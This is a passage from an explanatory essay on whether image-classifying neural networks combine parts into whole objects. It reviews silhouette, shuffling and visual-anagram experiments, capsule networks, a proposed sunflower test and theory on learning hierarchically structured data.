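Which cue a network prefers when they conflict doesn't show what it does when they agree, as they do in almost every photograph. The shape in these pictures also includes much more than the arrangement of parts, so a network could recognize the cat from one pointed ear.

### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

Silhouettes remove colour and surface texture, leaving only the outline. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reports what happened when researchers scrambled the parts of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. People's accuracy dropped to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers made small changes to the outline but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. The paper concludes that the networks encode short edges and how neighbouring edges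 relate, but not how these fit together as a whole.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, ran a cleaner version with animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette in half along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the two. This made the animals harder for people to recognize but not for the networks. One condition in the study's public data set, Baker (2022), *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*, is labelled "Frankenstein", a name also used in accounts of these stitched animals.

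The method would not work on a sunflower, because a sunflower photographed from the front is nearly symmetrical and flipping its lower half would barely change the image.

#### Networks trained on faces

Networks trained to identify faces gave a different result. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) changed the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, in some pictures, and replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's in others. Both networks they tested responded to both kinds of change, but moving the features altered the networks' representations more than replacing them did.

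The comparison depends on how far they moved the features, since a large shift isn't equivalent to a subtle replacement. But it shows that convolutional networks can represent arrangement. The difference may come from the task. Every face has the same parts in roughly the same places, so small differences in spacing help to tell people apart. Few ImageNet categories differ only in how their parts fit together, and there is no category for a heap of daisy petals.

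### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the reading of the cue-conflict images. They argue that style transfer copies colours and short contours along with texture, so several cues favour the "texture" answer. The transferred style also covers the background, which gives the texture's category a larger share of the picture. The volunteers answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

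Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disturbed the arrangement by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. The squares were about 75 pixels wide in a 3 × 3 grid and about 37 in a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. The test set had 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. Twenty volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

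| Accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small squares caused the biggest loss for every network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape (the form of parts) and have no built-in bias towards texture.

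The comparison between cues isn't entirely fair, though, because by the researchers' measures the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Even a network that used both cues equally should therefore show a larger drop after shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the squares meet. As a control, the researchers copied these lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. On a 4 × 4 grid, ResNet-50 with basic training scored 0.81 with the lines alone and 0.55 with the shuffle, so the lines accounted for a good part of the drop in score. The version with modern training scored 0.87 and 0.84, so moving the squares had little effect on its score beyond that of the lines.

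The drop on the 6 × 6 grid also does not show that a network uses large-scale arrangement, because shuffling would badly disrupt even BagNet, which cannot use arrangement beyond 33 pixels. A 33-pixel patch fits entirely inside a 37-pixel square at only about 2% of positions. At all others, it crosses a border and includes pieces of unrelated squares.

#### Flowers in squares

Burgert and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several smaller collections, including Oxford Flowers, where it reached 92% accuracy. Across these collections, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing the texture or removing the colour reduced it only a little. When they removed two cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left and close to zero with only colour.

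This weakens the suspicion, raised by the hand-designed colour classifier, that networks recognize flowers mostly by colour, but doesn't rule it out for frozen features, because fine-tuning lets the network learn new ones. Training also affected the results for flowers in particular. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on Oxford Flowers was only 52% accurate, but it kept a comparatively large share of that accuracy even after heavy shuffling, so it evidently relied on cues that survive in small pieces.

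### The same patches in two arrangements

Shuffled pictures show nothing recognizable as a whole, so a network can only lose accuracy on them. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of recognizable pictures, with each pair built from the same 16 square patches in different orders. One pair shows a wolf and an elephant, for example.

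An image generator made the pairs by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Each time, it estimated what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranged the patches and estimated what to remove to make the result look more like an elephant. It combined the two estimates before the next step.

The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would score 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that used no information about arrangement would give both pictures the same label and score 0.

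| Network | Training | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | Pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, also a ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |

Of the 72 pairs, ResNet-50 got 12 right and SigLIP got 56. BagNet got only four, so the small details where patches meet help very little. The most informative comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 networks, which have the same design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but one scored more than three times as high as the other. Across all 86 networks, the best scores came from transformers trained without labels or on captions. *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract about the same pairs, reports that both convolutional networks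 and transformers trained on labels fail the test even when they are as accurate as networks that pass it.

Training networks on ImageNet images repainted in the styles of paintings made little or no difference to the score, although it greatly increased their preference for shape in cue-conflict images. Doshi and colleagues also tested the complaint about backgrounds by removing the texture around the object in the cue-conflict images. Networks then chose the shape much more often, with an increase about as large as that from training on repainted images. A network can therefore gain a "shape bias" without getting any better at putting parts together.

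To find out where in a network arrangement starts to matter, the researchers compared representations layer by layer. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same patches remained more alike than two wolves made of different patches, through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, the two wolves became the more similar pair in the second half of the network, and by the final layer sharing the same patches made no difference. In DINOv2, the researchers also let each patch exchange information only with its nearest neighbours, applying this limit to one layer at a time. The score fell most when they limited the middle layers.

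The pictures are generated paintings of animals in black on grey, and a network trained only on photographs may fail on some of them because of that style. Requiring two correct answers also makes scores look low. If ResNet-50's mistakes on the two pictures were independent, its score of 16.7% would mean it named about 41% of single pictures correctly, well above the 11% expected from guessing. The networks with the highest scores also learned from much larger collections than ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions or of training without labels. Doshi and colleagues note that their test concerns whole objects and doesn't directly examine how a network composes them from parts.

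### Why the methods disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to call texture and what to call shape. In one test, Geirhos and colleagues covered a cat with a texture made of many small bottles. A network that answered "bottle" might have recognized the outline of a single bottle, which Geirhos's group counts as texture and Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Both accounts are compatible with a network that detects petals and ignores how they fit together.

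A more basic problem is that shuffling tests whether a network needs the arrangement, not whether it can use it. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on the 3 × 3 grid, even though they can tell a face from a jumble of features. A single square often contains an ear or a wheel, which is enough to name the object. The anagram pairs remove this shortcut because every patch belongs equally to both answers. Transformers trained with captions can do well on both tests because they can recognize an object from one piece and can also use the layout when the pieces fit both answers.

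The size of the pieces explains most of the remaining differences. ResNet-50 with basic training classifies images fairly well when they are cut into 75-pixel squares and shuffled, but badly when the squares are 37 pixels wide. It also recognizes few of the anagram pairs, whose patches are 64 pixels wide. It seems to depend on structures a few dozen pixels across, larger than a fine texture but smaller than most objects. On the 180-pixel sunflower, this would be about the size of a petal, or of a petal and the nearby edge of the disc. The evidence that ordinary ImageNet-trained networks combine simple features into complex ones is therefore much stronger for parts than for whole objects.

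Modern training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62% of normal. But that training includes pictures with pieces cut out or replaced by pieces of other pictures, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge resembles their test. The network may have learned to classify broken-up pictures without learning any more about how parts are arranged.

### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton long argued that pooling throws away information that a vision system needs. In 2017, he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published the best-known version of his alternative, which groups units into capsules. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers, rather than the single number an ordinary unit uses to represent how strongly a feature is present. The list is treated as an arrow in a space of several dimensions, whose length represents the probability that a part is present and whose direction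 represents the part's pose, such as its position, size and angle.

Each capsule predicts the output of the capsules above it. If u(i) is the output of a petal capsule, its prediction for flower capsule j is W(i, j) · u(i), where W(i, j) is a learned grid of weights. The flower capsule computes

s(j) = Σ c(i, j) · W(i, j) · u(i)

and shrinks the result to a length below 1. The network then increases the coefficients c of the predictions that agree with this result, decreases those of the others, and repeats the calculation a few times. Predictions that point the same way produce a long arrow, while scattered ones largely cancel out.

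A flower example can show how this would work using position alone. Suppose the centre of a flower head lies 65 pixels from the middle of each petal, on the side away from the tip. With positions measured in pixels from the top left corner, a petal at (177, 112) that points right gives a predicted centre of (112, 112), and so does a petal at (112, 47) that points up. Moving the second petal to (177, 47) without turning it changes its predicted centre to (177, 112). The two predictions no longer agree, so the evidence for a flower weakens, whereas a network that only added up petal responses would give both arrangements the same score.

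Capsules did well on handwritten digits, including overlapping ones. Cluttered pictures were harder because capsules tend to account for everything in view. Capsules haven't replaced ordinary networks for photographs, and the anagram results make them look less necessary. SigLIP and DINOv2 scored highly without capsules, which shows that a more standard design can become sensitive to arrangement through training.

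### A sunflower with displaced petals

The closest published experiment to a displaced-petal test seems to be one by Burgert and colleagues, who shuffled pieces of the images in the Oxford Flowers dataset. Their network had learned from labelled sunflowers, their grid cut through petals at arbitrary places, and their results cover all 102 kinds of flower together. The test proposed below uses the sunflower as a held-out category and cuts the images into pieces that match the flower's parts.

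Cut the flower head into eight equal wedges, like slices of cake, so that each contains some petals and a piece of the disc. Then make three pictures on the same plain background, with the same narrow gap around every piece:

- **Reassembled:** put the wedges back into a circle in a different order. Because the flower looks much the same from every side, the result is still a flower, and any drop in the score must come from the cuts.
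- **Rows:** lay the wedges in two rows of four, pointing alternately up and down. Petals still meet pieces of disc, but there is no ring.
- **Scattered:** separate the petals from the disc and spread everything out.

Different kinds of feature predict different scores:

| The network responds to | Reassembled | Rows | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals and disc texture anywhere | High | High | High |
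| Petals that touch a disc | High | High | Low |
| A ring of petals around a disc | High | Low | Low |

BagNet would be a useful comparison, since it can't produce the pattern in the last row except through chance effects where the picture was cut. A low score for the rows could also mean that the network depends on a round disc and not on the petals. A fourth picture, with the disc left whole and each petal turned sideways in its place, would help separate these explanations.

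The score could come from a linear probe for sunflowers on VGG-16's frozen features. But a probe trained to tell sunflowers from roses may not need to use the arrangement of parts, so it could give equal scores even if the features encode that arrangement. A stricter version would train the probe to separate reassembled daisy heads from rows of daisy wedges, then apply it unchanged to sunflowers. This would test whether the features contain any information about the arrangement.

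This version of the test needs to average each feature map over its positions before training the probe. Otherwise the probe could use the layout of the grid, even if every unit responded only to isolated petals. After averaging, the probe can get information about arrangement only from units that respond to combinations of parts. At conv4_3, where a unit's receptive field is 92 pixels wide, a unit could respond to how neighbouring wedges meet, but a single unit couldn't respond to the complete ring until conv5_3. If the probe did better at conv5_3 than at conv4_3, and a VGG-16 with random weights didn't show the same improvement, that would suggest that the network had learned to combine petals into a flower head.

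## Theory and experiments on data with a known hierarchy

Cutting a sunflower into wedges of petal and disc assumes that a network uses these parts, but nobody knows the true parts of a photograph. Some researchers therefore train networks on artificial data that they generate from their own rules. Because they know every part and how it fits into the whole, they can check whether a network finds the same parts and count how many examples it needs.

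### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates each example from its class label. The model replaces the label with a row of s parts, chosen from m rows that all stand for that class. It then replaces each part with s smaller parts in the same way, for L rounds in total. The network receives only the final row, which has d = s^L symbols, and must predict the class.

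With s = 2, the class "daisy" might become (flower head, stem) or (bud, leaf), and "flower head" might become (petals, disc). These names are illustrative, since the model's symbols have no meaning and the researchers draw the rules at random before training. Rows that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. No row can replace two symbols, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the bottom row to the class.

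Suppose there are 10 classes, with m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3. The class becomes two parts, then four, then eight. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among four synonyms, so each class has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible examples, and all ten have 163,840. In general, with n_c for the number of classes, the total is

n_c · m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

A deep network needs far fewer examples for training, about

P* = n_c · m^L

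which is 10 × 4³ = 640 here, or 0.4% of the possible inputs. A fourth level would raise the requirement to 2,560 examples and the number of possible inputs to 10.7 billion.

The formula summarizes experiments in which Cagnetta and colleagues varied m, L and the number of classes. They counted a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing, or 9% with ten classes. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the data had levels followed the formula closely, and deep fully connected networks gave similar results. The supporting calculation assumes a large m, so 640 is only a rough estimate for m = 4.

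### How a network discovers synonyms

Nobody tells the network which rows are synonyms, but it can find out from the labels. If two pairs of symbols stand for the same part, they appear equally often in each class. Suppose three pairs each occur 100 times at one position in the training data:

| Pair | In class A | In class B | In class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| (c, d) | 52 | 27 | 21 |
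| (a, d) | 18 | 31 | 51 |

The pairs (a, b) and (c, d) are probably synonyms, although they share no symbols. With only ten occurrences of each, chance differences could easily hide the match.

The number of examples needed follows from comparing the signal with the chance error in measuring it. With v symbols at each level, the signal is the relative amount by which the frequencies of different parts vary between classes, about (m^L / mv)^(−1/2). The chance error with P examples is about (P / (n_c · mv))^(−1/2). The two are equal when P = n_c · m^L, the same number at which deep networks learn the task.

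Cagnetta and colleagues also showed how training could pick up this signal. They analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer, which receives a single pair from each example. In the first training step, a hidden unit's response to a pair changes in proportion to

Σ a(α) · [ N(α) − N/n_c ]

where N(α) is the number of times the pair occurs in class α, N is its total number of occurrences, and a(α) is the unit's fixed output weight for that class. With output weights of 1, 0 and −1, the sum is 30 for (a, b), 31 for (c, d) and −33 for (a, d). The unit therefore starts to treat the two synonyms alike and the third pair differently.

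Once a layer has replaced each pair with a single symbol for the part, the row of eight becomes a row of four, and the next layer can repeat the process. To find out whether full-size networks work this way, the researchers swapped synonyms in the input and measured

S = mean |f(x) − f(x′)|² / mean |f(x) − f(y)|²

where f is a layer's activations, x′ is the example x with its synonyms swapped, and y is an unrelated example. A value near 0 means that the layer ignores the swap, and 1 means that the swap changes the activations as much as a different example would. Sensitivity to the lowest-level synonyms fell in the second layer at about the training-set size at which the network learned the task. Synonyms one level higher stopped mattering one layer later, and so on up the network.

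Experiments on data with a known hierarchy give more direct evidence of layer-by-layer composition than photographs have, because the researchers know which parts are correct. They also suggest that training on ImageNet-1k may not teach a network to treat a sunflower's yellow petals and a daisy's white petals as versions of one part. A network learns to treat two patterns as the same part if they predict the same labels. In ImageNet-1k, a ring of white petals predicts "daisy", while yellow petals are more likely to accompany other labels.

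### Shallow networks and missing hints

Fully connected networks with only two layers did much worse. In experiments with L = 2 and s = 2, the number of training examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of inputs the model could generate, so they had to train on a substantial share of those inputs.

Depth alone isn't enough, however. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks in the lazy regime, in which the hidden layers' weights barely change from their random starting values, so the layers learn no new features. The number of examples these networks needed grew exponentially with the length of the input, even though their layers matched the structure of the data.

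The labels also have to correlate with small parts of the input. When the researchers chose rules that made every part equally common in every class, the complete row still determined the class, but no single part gave any information about it. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such data from roughly m^L examples. Their proof trains one layer at a time and assumes that the designer knows s and can line up the filters with the parts. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture, supported by experiments and informal arguments.

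### Familiar attributes in new combinations

Another way to use data with known parts is to leave some combinations out of training. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), each picture has two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each. In training, each value appears in only k of its n possible combinations. With three colours, three shapes and k = 2, the network trains on six of the nine combinations and then has to name both attributes in pictures of the other three.

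The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on coloured digits, simple shapes and computer-rendered scenes. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Accuracy at naming digits, for example, fell by about 78%. If no 7 in the training set is red, red becomes evidence against "7", and nothing in training penalises the network for using it. In every data set, accuracy on one of the two attributes fell by only 3% to 17%, much less than on the other.

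Training on four times as many pictures didn't solve the problem, and accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower. But this experiment used k = 1, so each digit appeared in only one colour. A network could name every training digit by its colour alone, and more pictures of the same kind could not correct that. The result shows that more pictures can't make up for a lack of varied combinations, but it doesn't show whether they help once the combinations vary.

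Increasing the number of combinations helped much more:

| Share of combinations in training | What the features were like | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | A linear probe often could not identify the attributes | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | A probe could identify both attributes | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | The attributes also combined by simple addition | Above 90% on most data sets |

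These figures are probably optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues used the test pictures to choose the best point in training. They did this to find out what the networks could do under favourable conditions.

#### Why addition helps

Attributes combine by addition if the activations for a yellow daisy are the sum of one list of numbers for "yellow" and another for "daisy". The activations for an unseen combination then follow from familiar ones:

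yellow daisy = white daisy + yellow tulip − white tulip

If the three familiar flowers give (1, 4), (5, 2) and (1, 2), the yellow daisy should give (5, 4). Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others when features are exactly additive and the lists for different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, that would be 20 of the 100 combinations.

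They tested how close existing networks come to this, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With two combinations per value, the best network for each data set exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but none generalized perfectly. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argues that additive features are necessary as well as helpful. It proves that, under standard training, features must be additive if a linear classifier is to handle every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on. Different attributes must also change the features in directions at right angles to each other. The proof covers attributes with two values and particular kinds of training set.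 For three such attributes, one permitted set is a starting combination plus three others that each differ from it in one attribute. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO have this structure only in part, and the networks with more of it generalize better to new combinations.

Additive features suit colour and shape because either can change without the other. Finding them doesn't show that a network has built a petal from edges, which requires a feature that responds to the edges only in the right arrangement, as the invented petal unit did. A network could therefore recombine attributes very well without combining parts by their arrangement, as the sunflower requires.

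### Yellow daisies and sunflowers

If all the daisies in a training set were white, a yellow daisy would be a new combination of familiar attributes. The network would already have learned to name "yellow" and "daisy", and would only have to name them together. A sunflower is a new category and may also have new parts, such as its broad disc of spiralling florets, which may not resemble anything common in the training photographs.

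The network could therefore do poorly on sunflowers because it lacks a feature for one of the parts, not because it can't combine the parts it knows. The basic experiments with the Random Hierarchy Model don't separate these explanations either, because their test examples come from the same classes as the training examples.

Two extra classes could test whether a network has more trouble with new parts or with new arrangements of familiar ones. With ten symbols at each level, there are 100 possible pairs, and ten classes with four expansions each use 40. An eleventh class could use four of the remaining 60, making it a new arrangement of familiar parts. A twelfth could include a part whose own expansions never appeared in training. Researchers could train a network on the original ten classes, freeze it and fit a probe for each new class from a few examples. If the probes learned the eleventh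 class easily but not the twelfth, new parts would be the main obstacle.

### From symbols to photographs

Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They assumed m between 5 and 15 and L = 3, and estimated that a network would need between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to the number modern networks need. But nobody has measured m or L for photographs. With L = 4, the same values of m give 6,250 to about 506,000 examples, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs follow the model.

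The model also simplifies photographs. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) states that every example in the model has the same tree of parts, and that no row of symbols can stand for two different things. Each part also has a fixed position, there is no background, all synonyms are equally common, and no symbol is ever wrong. Several newer versions relax these assumptions, usually one or two at a time.

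#### Moving parts and empty space

Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added s₀ empty positions for every meaningful one and let the meaningful symbols shift among them. Convolutional networks then needed a number of examples proportional to

(s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^L

With one empty position per symbol, a convolutional network needs about four times as many training examples as it would with none, however many levels the hierarchy has. Networks that don't share weights between positions need twice as many for each level, so three levels multiply the requirement by 2³ = 8. Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the factor for convolutional networks is a square (here 2² = 4).

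The networks learned to ignore small shifts and swapped synonyms at the same training-set size. This makes sense because a shifted part and a synonym both leave the label unchanged. This connection may also explain why networks that are less sensitive to slight distortions of CIFAR-10 photographs tend to make fewer errors. But the empty space in this data is an easier background than the leaves and sky behind a flower, which contain features that may help to predict the label.

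#### Varying structure and ambiguous parts

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026), each part can expand into either two or three smaller ones, so position no longer determines where one part ends and the next begins. The same few symbols may also have several explanations. Photographs have similar ambiguities, since two neighbouring edges could belong to one petal or to the gap between two petals.

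For large numbers of symbols, the predicted requirement is

P* ≈ (p₂²/2)^(1 − L) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L − 1)

where m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part expansions per symbol, and p₂ is the probability of a two-part expansion. If both kinds are equally likely, each additional level multiplies the requirement by 8 · m₂, whereas in the original model it multiplies it by m. Experiments with convolutional networks and transformers agreed with the way the formula grows. The derivation describes a procedure that works, however, and doesn't prove that ordinary training follows it. Parley and colleagues say it is unclear how convolutional networks keep track of which parts are adjacent. Every branch of their trees also has the same number of levels, while a photograph could contain a plain sky beside an intricate flower.

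#### Rare parts and noisy symbols

Some versions of a part are much rarer than others. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made the probability of the k-th most common synonym proportional to k^(−(1 + a)) at one level of the hierarchy. The error then declined slowly with the number of training examples P, in proportion to P^(−a/(1 + a)), instead of dropping suddenly once the training set was large enough. With a = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples. A network might therefore learn the usual appearance of a petal early and an unusual one, such as a petal seen edge-on, much later.

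*Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (2026) drops the assumption that symbols are free of errors. Each symbol has one of two values and passes it to two symbols below, with some chance of error at each step. If that chance is 10%, a symbol three levels down matches the class about 76% of the time, from (1 + 0.8³)/2. The paper studies only linear classifiers, so it doesn't show how well a convolutional network would handle such errors.

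#### Learning without labels

Networks can also get hints without labels. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, studied networks that learn by predicting their own hidden features in another part of the same example. Once such a network has found the smallest parts, it can use them to predict neighbouring parts, and then do the same one level up. Each level is about as hard to learn as the one below, so the network needs roughly v · m³ examples regardless of depth, apart from logarithmic factors. With v = 10, m = 4, six levels and ten classes, that is about 640 examples, compared with about 41,000 for learning from labels.

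This method finds every level except the classes, which still require labels. It could help explain why DINOv2, which belongs to a family of networks trained in a similar way, did so well on pictures made from rearranged patches. But the theory is about artificial symbols, not photographs.

#### Do photographs have this kind of hierarchy?

All these models assume that the class depends on every part, so changing one symbol can change the answer. This assumption may matter more than those of fixed positions or clean symbols. BagNet's results showed that one part of a photograph is often enough to identify the class, so a network can classify photographs without learning the hierarchy that the artificial task would force it to learn.

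There is some evidence that photographs have a similar structure. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) describes what happens when researchers add noise to a picture and let an image generator remove it. With a little noise, only details change. At a certain level of noise, the object suddenly becomes something else, although some of its original details may survive as parts of the new object. The hierarchical model predicts both the sudden change and the surviving details.

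This result concerns pictures from a generator, not the features of a classifier. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that another common way to describe images at several scales, based on waves of different sizes, has no tree of parts. Generators do seem able to learn a hierarchy when the data has one. On two-level data from the Random Hierarchy Model, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that the number of examples a generator needed grew with m, roughly as m^(L + 1). The generator's hidden layers also became less sensitive to swapped synonyms as the training set grew.

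Tomasini and Wyart point out that researchers still lack a way to measure sensitivity to synonyms in photographs, and suggest that image generators could provide one. A generator could alter the details of the petals in photographs of daisies and sunflowers while keeping the flowers recognizable. Researchers could then pass the original and altered pictures through VGG-16 and calculate S at each layer. If S fell with depth for daisies but stayed high for sunflowers, the network would have learned to ignore these changes in a daisy's petals but not in a sunflower's.
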